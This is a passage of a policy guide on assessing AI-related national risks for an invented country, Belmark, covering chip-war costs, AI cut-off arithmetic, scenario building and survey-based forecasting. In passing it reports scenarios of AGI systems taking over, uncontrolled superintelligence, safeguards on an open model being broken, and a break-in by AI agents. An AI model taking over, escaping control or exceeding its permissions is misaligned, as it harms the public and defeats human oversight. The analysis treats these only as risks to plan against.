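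### If Taiwan's chips stopped

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world GDP. Its economists consider such a war unlikely for now.

The economists start with the loss of Taiwan's chips, which make up 62 percent of the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. They assume that in a war China would halt its own chip exports too, and that other factories would run short of materials. They also assume that any industry using chips cuts its output in line with supply, as a carmaker must stop if it lacks one essential part. Under these assumptions, production outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and by 65 percent for cars, machinery and other goods containing chips. The economists then use input-output tables, which record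 what industries buy from one another, to estimate the knock-on losses, for example in metals when car plants close.

The economists next assume that trade between the United States and China stops entirely, that American allies and China impose 50 percent tariffs on each other, and that East Asian ports lose capacity. When an industry is hit by both missing chips and lost exports, they count only the larger loss so that they don't count the same lost output twice. They also add a financial panic similar in scale to the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

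The industries that directly use chips produce almost $6 trillion a year. Losing even 75 percent of that would come to about $4.5 trillion, so more than half of the total loss comes from knock-on losses, trade and finance. This helps explain why the results vary so much by country. South Korea would lose 23 percent of GDP, Japan 14.7 percent, China 11 percent, the European Union 10.9 percent, the United States 6.6 percent and Britain 6.1 percent.

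The headline figure depends heavily on how well factories cope without chips. The global loss would exceed 15 percent if every chip-dependent production line stopped completely, though stockpiles would reduce the loss. The economists think a war might last a few months, but they calculate losses over a full year to make comparison easier. On the same basis, a Chinese blockade without a war would cost 5.3 percent of world GDP. The economists leave out any disruption to China's exports of critical minerals, and warn that a crash in AI shares could make the financial damage worse than their model implies. Because a Taiwan war could cause an investment collapse, a ministry cannot treat the two as separate risks.

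The war would cost Belmark about $37 billion if its economy resembled Britain's and $138 billion if it resembled South Korea's. The assessor has to find out what Belmark's factories make and which ports they use before choosing a figure in that range. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to exhaust chip inventories within weeks, so assembly lines would slow well before AI services did.

### If AI took the jobs that pay the taxes

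Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. If companies replace workers with AI, a country's output may stay the same or grow while its tax receipts fall, so GDP is a poor measure of this exposure.

An extreme scenario published in February 2026 by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, combined soaring GDP in 2028 with American unemployment of 10.2 percent and a fall of about 38 percent in the S&P 500, according to The Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years*. After it appeared, the main American share indices fell by more than 1 percent and IBM's shares fell by 13 percent. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) objected that someone who correctly predicts a technology's progress may still get its economic effects wrong.

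Some signs point to a shift from wages to profits. McGeever reports in *Can Wall Street boom soothe workers' pain?* that American workers' share of output has fallen to a record low of 54.1 percent, though that figure does not show how much AI contributed. Published estimates of what such a shift would cost governments are much scarcer than estimates for a Taiwan war. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has urged the European Union to stress-test its tax and social protection systems against rapid job losses.

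A ministry can do a rough test itself. Suppose that wages in Belmark total $300 billion a year, that the government takes 30 percent of them in income tax and social contributions, and that AI eliminates 5 percent of the wage bill. Workers lose $15 billion and the treasury loses $4.5 billion, before it pays any unemployment benefits. How much the treasury recovers depends on who receives the $15 billion. It recovers $3 billion through a 20 percent profits tax if the money becomes profit for companies in Belmark, but very little if those companies pay most of it to American AI suppliers. That gives the government a reason to keep its digital services tax, although the tax could start a dispute that leads to a cut-off.

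### Belmark's $6 billion

For the cut-off itself, the assessor can use a simple formula:

*loss = yearly output that depends on foreign AI × length of the cut-off in years × share that Belmark cannot replace*

Assume that AI-dependent activity is 4 percent of Belmark's GDP, or $24 billion a year. If the cut-off lasts six months and Belmark can replace half of the lost activity, the cost is $24 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $6 billion, or 1 percent of a year's GDP. The table shows how the cost changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

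| Assumption | Lower case | Loss | Higher case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-dependent share of GDP (4%) | 2% | $3 billion | 8% | $12 billion |
| Length of cut-off (6 months) | 1 month | $1 billion | 12 months | $12 billion |
| Share replaced (50%) | 80% | $2.4 billion | 20% | $9.6 billion |

Belmark loses $0.2 billion if all three lower cases hold and $38.4 billion, nearly 200 times as much, if all three higher cases hold. Reporting only the $6 billion estimate would make it look far more certain than it is.

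The 4 percent is the hardest number to establish. Belmark's spending on AI services is recorded in invoices, but it could greatly understate its exposure, because a bank may pay little for the system that screens its payments and still have to stop payments without it. Counting the whole output of every organisation that uses AI would greatly overstate the exposure, since most of them could do part of their work by older methods. Switching the service off in a few offices for a day would give better evidence than either measure.

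Assuming that half the activity can be replaced throughout also hides when the losses occur. Belmark might replace nothing in the first two months and three quarters of the activity in the next four. It would still lose $6 billion, but $4 billion of that would fall in the first two months. A one-month cut-off would then cost $2 billion, double the figure in the table. A backup that could carry half the load from the first day would save $2 billion over the six months, so the government should focus more on how fast a backup starts than on how much it can eventually carry.

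The formula also leaves out the price of replacement services, business that moves abroad permanently, and knock-on losses of the kind Bloomberg Economics estimates from input-output tables. These omissions make the $6 billion estimate too low. It may be too high in one respect, because companies can catch up on some delayed work once service returns. GDP barely reflects the harm to a patient whose scan nobody reads in time, so the health ministry would have to report that separately. The formula also doesn't count what Belmark would lose by giving in to a threat, such as the revenue from its digital tax.

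## Building scenarios

Belmark's $6 billion estimate assumes that the country can replace half of the AI services it loses. Whether it could do so depends on events it does not control, such as whether Chinese companies keep publishing models that anyone can download. Assessors handle several such unknowns together by testing a government's plans against a set of scenarios.

Scenario building is older than AI, and the energy company Shell and the UN's climate panel both use versions of it. An assessor lists the uncertainties, picks the few that matter most and can vary independently, and combines their possible outcomes. The assessor then discards the combinations that make no sense, writes each remaining one as a story of cause and effect, and lists early signs that it is happening.

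### Choosing what to vary

The European scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* began with 25 uncertainties, each chosen because a change in it could alter a major decision about policy, investment or research. The researchers kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. They dropped "upstream" uncertainties, which matter mainly through their effect on others on the list, and "downstream" ones, which mostly follow from others. They classed a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as upstream because it would slow the growth of compute and make an arms race more likely, and job losses as downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

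Sorting uncertainties this way suits a study of where AI is heading, but it can exclude some that matter to a particular state. Belmark, for example, imports all its chips, so a blockade would hurt it directly, whatever the effect on the arms race. An assessor who borrows another group's list of uncertainties should therefore also review the ones that group excluded.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026) builds its scenarios from only two uncertainties: how concentrated frontier AI will be in 2035, and how coherent its governance will be by then. The questionnaire behind the project, the *AI Global Order Survey*, defines frontier AI as highly concentrated if two or three actors can build it and widely distributed if dozens can. It defines governance as fully coherent if all major countries follow common, enforced rules, and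 fully fragmented if each runs its own competing framework.

Combining the number of frontier AI builders with whether they share common rules gives four scenarios, and a foreign ministry would need different diplomacy in each. If a few actors build frontier AI under common rules, Belmark should try to influence those rules while the powers are writing them. If those few actors have rival rules, Belmark may have to choose a side. If dozens of actors build it under common rules, Belmark could choose among suppliers. If dozens build it without common rules, Belmark would still have many suppliers but little protection against the reckless ones.

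The grid is easy to remember, but the word "actor" is ambiguous. It could mean companies, in which case frontier AI has already begun to spread, or countries, in which case only the United States and China have it. The Council suspects that different understandings of diffusion may help explain why the experts it surveyed split into two camps. An assessor should define the ends of an axis clearly enough that two people would put today's world at the same point on it.

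Neither axis covers how capable AI becomes, so the same quarter of the grid includes both a world where dozens of actors have today's models and a very different one where dozens have superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in every field). Segal, who worked on the project, has written elsewhere that AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on the technology's trajectory.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, make capability their first question. Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, also asks whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough and whether China is racing for the frontier. Three questions with two answers each give eight worlds:

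| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | 1. A mix of arms race and space race | 2. The United States stands alone |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | 3. All-out proliferation | 4. A brief American lead |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | 5. A grinding innovation race | 6. A comfortable American lead |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | 7. A race to spread systems abroad | 8. A contest over deployment, as with 5G |

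This design is good for testing a particular policy. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip export controls as far as enforcement allows in World One. In World Three the controls might only buy time, and they would be useless if China had a good supply of its own chips. In World Seven they could do harm, because China would get round them while American companies lost customers abroad. Two officials may therefore disagree about export controls only because they disagree about which world they live in.

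### Combining and discarding

A few variables can produce many scenarios. *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, varies how fast AI improves (five speeds), how reliably people can control it (two levels) and how many actors are at the frontier (many, two or one). Combining these gives 30 scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota developed them at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, for a workshop it held with Canada's Privy Council Office.

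They kept five scenarios. In "AI Stall", progress nearly stops but people keep adopting existing systems. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is very capable but falls short of AGI, and it could suddenly leap forward. The other three involve superintelligence by 2030: rivals each control one, a single actor controls the only one, or nobody controls it. There is no AGI scenario because they expect AGI to be a brief stage. Once a developer has one system that matches a human expert, the developer can run many copies of it at high speed.

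Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence built that soon. They still include two scenarios in which people do control it, because some companies and policymakers are counting on that outcome. This is a sound reason to include an unlikely scenario, since a government ought to know what would happen if someone else's plan succeeded.

The Centre for Future Generations turned its nine uncertainties into yes-or-no questions, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then used morphological analysis, a method that lists every combination and removes those that fail some test. Judging 512 futures one at a time would be hopeless, so the researchers looked at pairs and triplets of answers. A bad pair rules out every future that contains it. They describe four removals:

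| Combination removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the US lead over China is under a year, and no international agreement exists | Inconsistent while companies lead development |
| The US and China race with huge state projects, but AI cannot greatly speed up AI research | Implausible, because governments would see less at stake |
| Powerful models are free to download, and safeguards prevent large-scale misuse | Possible, but less relevant to policymakers |
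| AI cannot greatly speed up AI research, and no reliable method keeps highly capable AI to its developers' goals | Less relevant, because weaker AI makes the missing method matter less |

These rules, applied strictly, leave 210 combinations. At least one more rule seems necessary, because it is hard to imagine AI agents that triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably finish a six-step office task. Excluding that pairing leaves 126 combinations. The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines, which they revised after comments from 20 outside experts. The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings.

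Applying the third rule in the table would be a mistake for Belmark. The researchers say they left out safe, powerful, downloadable models because misuse matters more for policy, not because they consider such models unlikely. A future with these models may be the best one available to a country that wants a backup no foreign government can switch off, so Belmark's assessor would have to add that scenario back.

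RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sorts eight scenarios by whether one actor or several develop AGI, and by which of four results follows: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development halts. With several developers, the scenarios are, in the same order, a leading coalition of democracies, a second cold war, a "Wild Frontier" where companies and criminals gain at the expense of states, and a treaty that both great powers evade. With one developer, they are American dominance like that of the 1990s, Chinese dominance, a takeover by the AGI systems themselves, and a crisis in which China may act against Taiwan.

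Putting results on an axis forces the writers to cover outcomes they might prefer to ignore, and readers can ask what would have to be true for each to happen. But the grid cannot show what concentration leads to, because it puts every result in both rows by design. Pavel and colleagues also mention a fifth result, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on the rest of the world, but they include it in the first two. American officials may not need it listed separately, but it could be the most important result for Belmark.

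Each set would give Belmark's minister something different. Sullivan and Feldman's worlds show how Washington might treat allies, both as partners in export controls and as markets for American systems. The Canadian set is the most useful on catastrophe, and also on a dilemma Belmark already faces: a country that adopts too little AI falls behind, while one that adopts too much creates new points of failure. The European set comes closest to the minister's fear, because in "Silicon blackmail", one ending of Big AI, a few firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them.

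### Stories and early signs

A combination of answers says nothing about how the world gets there. The writer has to supply the causes, and this often reveals gaps.

Plateau shows how a causal story can help a government. A fictional company, FrontierAI, begins a training run in 2027 with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending the run disappoints, investors pull out, and slower progress gives most people time to adapt. In the other it succeeds, and rivals hire away the researchers who know how to repeat it. Four months later a second company publishes a comparable model with safeguards against malicious retraining. A research group breaks the safeguards, uncensored copies spread, and criminals use them against retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the publication of very large models, but nobody can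 recall the copies already in circulation. The story shows that governments have to act in the few months between the breakthrough and the publication.

RAND's Taiwan scenario is weaker. It belongs in the column where AGI development halts, but it ends with the danger of a conflict escalating out of control and never shows how the conflict would stop anyone from developing AGI. It does explain well why China might take risks if it feared falling permanently behind. Pavel and colleagues list the assumptions behind each scenario, following a RAND planning method from the 1990s. One assumption is that controlling key supplies would be enough to stop a rival, which they say may be false.

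Listing assumptions also helps assessors find early signs, because they can watch for evidence that an assumption is failing. The European set suits this purpose because its definitions are specific, although people could still disagree about borderline cases. Its future of powerful downloadable models begins when somebody publishes a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Its international agreement must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China.

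A useful sign must also be more likely in one future than in another. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5 times a year in its Plateau scenario and 3.5 times in Takeoff, so several years of data could help distinguish the two. Growth starts at 3.25 times a year in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, so the same data would not distinguish those scenarios. News that the US and Chinese governments had each put more than $10 billion into a project to outpace the other would be much better evidence of which was unfolding.

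Sullivan and Feldman want American intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, the time rivals take to copy new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment. The Council on Foreign Relations considers single events. For example, a government nationalising a leading AI company would point towards concentration, while a major open release would point towards diffusion. Some changes may come without warning. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly interchangeable, because one breakthrough could end the plateau.

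### What events have overtaken

Several of these scenarios make claims about specific dates that an assessor can now check, and Plateau's have proved the least accurate so far. In it, AI progress levels off by late 2026 amid a shortage of investment, and defence analysts no longer expect AI to give a decisive military edge. Investment has held up, however, and Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws has obvious military uses. At international finance meetings in April, central bankers and other financial leaders raised Mythos in private as often as they raised slow growth or debt, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*. Plateau was right that programmers would use coding agents routinely by mid-2026. Progress could still level off, but at a much higher level than in the scenario.

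By contrast, AI has advanced faster than parts of the Canadian set anticipated. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents by 2030 complete complex tasks in fields such as coding that would take an expert hours or days. They often do so already, about four years early. The grid defines AI Stall as AI in 2030 being similar to that of 2025, which the models of 2026 have already made impossible. The written version of the scenario sensibly uses 2026 as the baseline.

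RAND's scenario of American dominance requires rivals to be more than a year behind, but Chinese developers are not that far behind. It also assumes that AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. The Firefox developers' experience with Mythos is some evidence against that assumption, though a large software maker can repair its products faster than a hospital can update its old machines. The treaty scenario begins with an AI accident serious enough to frighten governments into an agreement. No treaty followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, but Pavel and colleagues had something worse in mind, such as damage to critical infrastructure.

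Four of the nine European questions also now have answers, though any of these could change. Useful AI agents exist, the American lead over China is under a year, no developer is a year ahead of the rest, and there is no binding international agreement. The five open questions leave 2⁵ = 32 combinations, 15 of which are consistent with the four published rules. An assessor could repeat this exercise every few months with little effort.

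### How scenarios mislead

A grid works badly if its axes depend on each other. In Sullivan and Feldman's World Two, the United States reaches superintelligence while China is not racing, but they expect that in that case China would start racing "overnight". World Two would come to resemble World One, so China's behaviour depends partly on the first axis. The Council on Foreign Relations' grid has a similar problem, because most of the experts the Council surveyed expected a serious accident both to concentrate frontier AI and to make governance more coherent. Pavel and colleagues concede that their axes are not fully independent either.

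In politics, the two questions that form the axes of a scenario grid are rarely fully independent. An assessor can check whether they are too closely linked by asking if the answer to one would greatly change the guess about the other. If it would, some corners of the grid are much less likely than they look, and the assessor should say so or choose another axis.

Another fault is to include one future that everybody is meant to prefer. Anthropic's *2028* clearly does this, with one good future and one bad. These scenarios can persuade readers, but they cannot test the company's recommendations, because neither shows Washington following them and things going wrong anyway. RAND's coalition of democracies is also a favoured future, and Pavel and colleagues openly say that many policymakers and technologists hope for it. The European set partly avoids the problem by giving each scenario two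 endings, so even slow progress can end badly.

The most common mistake in building scenarios is to treat a vivid story as a likely one. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, because each added event must also happen. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only about an 11 percent chance of happening.

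*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a detailed account of superhuman AI arriving within a few years. A footnote explained that the story used roughly the most likely date for AGI, and that their median date, by which they thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of having arrived, was somewhat later. The most likely single year may have only a 20 percent chance of being right. In November 2025 a note at the front repeated the point "to prevent misunderstandings", which suggests that many readers had missed the footnote.

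Counting scenarios is a similarly misleading way to judge probability. Three of the five Canadian scenarios have superintelligence by 2030 because Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately chose extreme and neglected cases. A minister who took all five as equally likely would infer a 60 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030, although nobody had estimated that probability.

Assessors disagree about whether to give scenarios likelihoods. The Centre for Future Generations considered it but decided against it, so that readers would take every scenario seriously. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick the scenario they think most likely, test each policy against it, guard against the worst of the others and revise the likelihoods as evidence comes in. The Centre's approach is better for a first discussion, when people may dismiss scenarios that sound strange, but a finance ministry that has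 to pay for a policy will eventually need likelihoods.

### Four worlds for Belmark

The minister's question specifies the speed of AI progress and assumes that only a few companies develop frontier AI. Both are reasonable assumptions over three years, so the assessor does not need an axis for either. Belmark's digital tax does not belong on an axis because Belmark decides it. A Taiwan blockade would interrupt chip supplies in every scenario, so the assessor can test all of them against it separately.

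The two main uncertainties are whether the US government will keep American AI services available to allies without political conditions, and whether downloadable open-weight models will remain nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

| | Open-weight models stay close | Open-weight models fall far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Washington keeps access open | Open market | Comfortable dependence |
| Washington attaches conditions | Pressure with a way out | Captive customer |

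The axes are somewhat linked, because a threat is less useful to Washington if Belmark has a good alternative. But the second axis depends mostly on Beijing and on companies in China, and all four combinations are plausible.

"Captive customer" might begin with a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a downloaded model. China then tells its developers to stop publishing their best models, and within a year the free models are well behind. The United States, now the only practical supplier, gives Belmark 60 days to drop its digital tax. Belmark's cabinet gives in because the hospitals have no backup.

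The assessor can then try three policies in every world, using the invented figures for a six-month cut-off. With no backup, Belmark loses $6 billion if good open-weight models exist, and $9.6 billion if they do not and it can replace only a fifth of the lost activity. A small backup costs $0.3 billion. It consists of machines inside Belmark, a downloaded model that engineers have already connected to hospitals and payment systems, and a yearly drill. It carries half the load from the first day in "Pressure with a way out", but only 40 percent throughout in "Captive customer", where the stored model is out of date. A national data centre costs $3 billion and, on a pessimistic view, is still unfinished when the cut-off comes. The table adds the cost of each policy to the loss, in billions of dollars:

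| Policy | Open market | Comfortable dependence | Pressure with a way out | Captive customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Small backup | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| National data centre | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12.6 |

One way to compare the policies without probabilities is by regret, which is how much more a policy costs in a given world than the best policy there. The small backup's maximum regret is $0.3 billion, the amount Belmark would have wasted if access stayed open. The maximum is $2.1 billion for having no backup and $5.1 billion for the data centre. The small backup also passes the Taiwan test, since its machines would already be in the country. It is the only one of the three policies that does reasonably well in every world, though it would still leave Belmark with heavy losses in the two bad ones.

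Belmark has to buy the machines and store the model while both are available, because in the "Captive customer" scenario it would be too late. The assessor should also agree with the minister on signs that would justify a bigger backup, such as an American rule requiring a licence to sell AI services to foreign governments, or the best open-weight model falling more than a year behind the closed ones on tests that Belmark's own hospitals run. A public threat from Washington would be a poor sign to wait for, because switching to other models takes two to six months.

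The backup can have low regret and still not be worth buying. In a six-month cut-off, it saves $2 billion if open-weight models stay close and $2.4 billion if they fall behind. On these figures, it pays for itself only if the chance of such a cut-off within three years is above 15 percent in the first case or 12.5 percent in the second. An assessor who thinks the chance is nearer 5 percent would have to justify the backup by harms that the table leaves out, such as untreated patients and concessions made under threat.

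## Estimating likelihood and ranking risks

To decide whether to pay for a backup, Belmark needs a forecast of how likely a long cut-off is. The best-known publications offer lists of top risks, indices of news coverage and surveys of experts. These are useful for other purposes, but none gives the probability of a defined event.

### What a place on a list means

Eurasia Group published its ten risks for 2026 on 5 January. Ian Bremmer, who leads the firm, said in a video that it ranks them by "the impact, the likelihood and the imminence, altogether", as AlterNet reports, and that a risk must matter worldwide to qualify. The order can depend on how the firm combines these three quantities. For example, analysts might score one risk 10 for impact, 2 for likelihood and 8 for imminence, and another 6 on all three. Adding the scores would put the first risk ahead by 20 to 18, but multiplying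 them would put the second ahead by 216 to 160. Bremmer's description is consistent with either method, and also with analysts agreeing on a ranking through discussion.

A rank also hides distances. The eighth risk on a list may be almost as serious as the third, or far less serious.

Eurasia Group's argument for ranking AI eighth started with investors' expectations, which it thought AI could not meet in the short term, even though it expected the technology to be revolutionary. The best models still made things up, and they excelled at some tasks while failing unpredictably at others. Only about 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods and services, according to the Census Bureau, yet share prices already reflected expectations of a revolution. In its full report, the firm expected cumulative AI investment to exceed $3 trillion by 2030 and estimated that AI revenue would have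 to grow about tenfold to justify the spending and the valuations. Cheap Chinese models would make that growth harder to achieve. The firm therefore expected some developers to copy social media companies by putting advertisements into conversations, exploiting personal data and tuning chatbots to keep people talking.

This argument is strongest on likelihood and imminence. Companies were already trying out advertisements in chatbots, and some wanted to show profits before going public. The firm also cited a survey in which 42 percent of American high-school students said they or their friends used AI for companionship, and 19 percent for a romantic relationship. The evidence on impact is weaker. The firm predicted that people would become less able to concentrate and easier to manipulate, which would damage democracy, and pointed to falling literacy and numeracy scores in the West. But scores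 were falling before chatbots were widely used, and any effect on democracy would probably take much longer than the single year the list covers.

AI was also eighth on the 2025 list, in an entry called "AI unbound" about the lack of rules for the technology. By 2026 the firm was worried about something quite different, but the ranking didn't show the change. The 2026 report also discussed a crash in AI shares and the spread of autonomous drones in separate, unranked boxes. Eighth place therefore applied to only one AI risk, and it would have changed if the report had divided the subject differently.

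In the passage most relevant to Belmark, from the entry on North American trade, Bremmer and Kupchan noted that Canada had scrapped its digital services tax under American pressure and that Washington had given up nothing in return. No services had to be cut off to get this concession, so it is evidence for the pathway in which a threat alone causes the harm.

### Why attention is not probability

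The attention score on BlackRock's dashboard comes from a language model that rates each sentence in brokers' reports and financial news by its relevance to a given risk and by whether its tone is positive or negative. This is an improvement on keyword searches, which would count the standard list of risks at the end of an analyst's report as analysis. BlackRock gives brokers' reports more weight than news stories because it wants to measure investors' attention rather than the public's.

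The firm then compares the current level with the past five years. Roughly:

*attention score = (current level − historical average) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how much the level usually varies. A score of zero means average attention, and a score of one means attention is one standard deviation above average. If Belmark's assessor built such an index for AI cut-offs, and brokers mentioned the subject an average of 20 times a month with a standard deviation of 10, a threat from Washington that produced 60 mentions in a month would raise the score to 4. That would show that investors had noticed the threat, but not that a cut-off had become four times as likely, or even that it was likely.

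The attention a risk receives may not match its probability, for several reasons. BlackRock gives recent readings more weight when it calculates the average, so a risk that stays in the news comes to count as normal and its score drifts back towards zero, even if the danger is as great as before. Brokers also write about what moves prices, so a risk to Nvidia's sales will always get attention, while a cut-off in a country of Belmark's size might not appear in any report until the day it happened.

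Firms also often add risks to their lists in response to events. BlackRock made energy security a separate risk in May 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock flags energy security as top-tier risk amid Iran conflict fallout* (2026). By then the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had already kept more than a billion barrels of crude oil from the market.

BlackRock also scores whether a risk is "priced in". A score of 1 means markets have moved exactly as the firm would expect if the risk came true, and −1 means they have moved the opposite way. This comes closer to showing what investors believe, since they have put money behind those beliefs, but prices can follow the expected pattern for other reasons. Chip shares, for example, might fall because investors fear a blockade or because sales were disappointing.

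The firm's specialists rate likelihood over "the near term". In May they rated energy security and a regional war in the Middle East as high, and strategic competition between the United States and China as medium. These ratings are too coarse for Belmark. Most people would call both a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance "low", but the calculation below shows that only the 10 percent chance would justify a full backup.

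BlackRock's October 2026 dashboard presents the conflict in Iran as the main influence on geopolitical risk. Its AI coverage has focused on the technology contest between the United States and China. In a summer edition quoted in International Intrigue's *Wall Street's geopol bets*, BlackRock said it did not expect meaningful cooperation between the two countries on frontier AI in the near term. The newsletter agreed, but noted that a summit in May had led to a dialogue on AI best practices. The quoted sentence does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether such a dialogue would prove BlackRock wrong.

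### What experts believe

The Council on Foreign Relations based its four scenarios for 2035 on two scales, which measure how concentrated frontier AI is and how coherent its governance is. It asked more than 350 people from around the world, with knowledge of AI, security, governance, civil society or law, to place the future on each scale using a slider from 0 to 100.

Respondents largely agreed on governance. The mean score was 32 and the median was 29. More than 80 percent chose a score below 50, so either average is a fair summary of the group. A score of 32 means that a respondent expects rather weak common rules, not that they see a 32 percent chance of coherent rules.

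The experts disagreed about how widely AI capabilities would spread. Forty-six percent expected them to be concentrated in two or three actors, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to build frontier AI. Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60. An average would hide this split. If everyone in the first group had answered 20 and everyone in the second had answered 80, the mean would be about 52, a score that nobody gave. A minister who was told that experts expected "moderate diffusion" would prepare for an outcome that few of them expected.

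An assessor should report both camps' views and find out why they disagree. The Council suggests that they may disagree about scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more compute and data. If so, new evidence about AI progress could bring their views closer. If the camps instead understood diffusion differently, a clearer question might remove part of the disagreement at once.

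The Council also asked what would change people's estimates. Of the respondents, 53 percent said a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate frontier AI, and 43 percent said the same of a binding international treaty, perhaps because they had Cold War arms control in mind. Large protests were expected by 54 percent to have minimal effect on who can build frontier AI. These answers may be more useful to an assessor than the headline scores, because they connect the estimates to events the assessor can watch for.

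The percentage of people who say yes in a survey is also easy to misread as a probability. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey in which 58 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2036. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. If people say yes whenever they think AGI is at least 50 percent likely, the average probability in the group could be anywhere from 29 percent to close to 79 percent. It would be 29 percent if everyone who said yes put the chance at 50 percent and everyone else put it at zero. It would be close to 79 percent if everyone who said yes was certain and everyone else put the chance just under 50 percent.

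The same caution applies to Taiwan, whose chips Belmark needs. In the survey, 70 percent of respondents thought China would try to take the island by force within ten years, up from 65 percent a year earlier and 50 percent the year before that. The trend shows that more respondents are worried, but it is not a direct estimate of the chance of an invasion.

Experts can also share the same mistaken view. In the survey, 58 percent of respondents expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Two of the Atlantic Council's own specialists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, replied that this was very likely wrong, since at 2025 growth rates China's economy would not overtake America's until 2041. Many respondents were probably relying on a forecast that was common before the pandemic but that economists have since revised. When the answer can be calculated, a few specialists who have done the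 calculation may be a better guide than a large survey.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" eighth among the risks for 2026, thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten. The Forum suggests that people see the harms as distant, or as part of other risks such as disinformation and war. This could explain the low ranking over two years but not the high one for 2026.

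More likely, the rankings measure different things. For 2026, the Forum counted how many people chose each risk as the top one. AI got 4 percent, or about 50 of 1,300 people, and placed eighth because most of the votes went to a few other risks. For longer periods, the Forum ranked risks by severity scores, so a small group with strong fears has much less influence.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result on AI |
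|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | More than 350 people who knew about foreign policy, AI or related fields | Where 2035 would fall on two scales | Weak common rules; a split over who can build frontier AI |
| World Economic Forum | More than 1,300 people from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society | Severity of 33 risks over one, two and ten years | 8th, 30th and 5th |
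| Aylward and colleagues | 447 citizens of 72 countries | What the world would be like in 2036 | 58 percent expect AGI; 56 percent expect a positive effect on world affairs and 32 percent a negative one |

The last two results are compatible, because the same person could expect AI to do more good than harm and still consider the harm severe. The groups were also different. The Atlantic Council drew its respondents from its own network, according to its *Global Foresight 2036*. About half were American, roughly three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. This survey and the Forum's both closed in 2025, so neither group could take account of Claude Mythos Preview.

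Answers also vary by region. In a United Nations survey of about 1,300 people in early 2026, AI risks stood out in East and Southeast Asia, while Europeans and North Americans were more concerned about war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The UN cautions that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk", and the same is true of the other surveys. They are useful for showing which dangers officials and executives take seriously, which may itself affect what governments do.

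### Writing a question and pooling the answers

A forecasting question has to be clear enough for a stranger to settle it on the closing date. "Will Washington restrict Belmark's access to AI?" fails, because a delay in one licence might count. The $6 billion estimate assumes a cut-off of six months, so the question has to assume the same:

*Will Belmark's banks, hospitals and ministries lose more than half of their foreign AI services for at least 180 days in a row, starting in 2027?*

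The assessor also has to name the source that will be used to judge whether the event happened, such as monthly usage figures from Belmark's communications regulator, and decide how to treat borderline cases. For example, if one supplier leaves for commercial reasons, the loss should count, since the hospitals would be affected just as badly. A 30-day cut-off needs a separate question because it is more likely and would do less harm.

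Forecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened. Suppose that 30 American allies have depended on these services for three years and that none has suffered a long cut-off. That makes 90 country-years without a case. If the true chance were 3 percent a year for each country, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no cases, and if it were 1 percent, there would be about a 40 percent chance. Forecasters can therefore treat 10 percent a year as very implausible, but they cannot use this record to tell 1 percent from 2. The record is also weaker evidence than 90 independent country-years would be, because a single change of policy in Washington could affect all 30 countries at once.

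Forecasters can also break the event into steps and multiply the probabilities. One forecaster might put the chance of a serious dispute with Washington next year at 25 percent, the chance that a dispute leads to a cut-off at 10 percent, and the chance that a cut-off lasts six months at 40 percent, which gives 1 percent overall. A colleague who thinks each step is 1.5 times as likely would use 37.5, 15 and 60 percent, and get 3.4 percent. Small disagreements about each step can therefore produce final estimates that differ by a factor of more than three.

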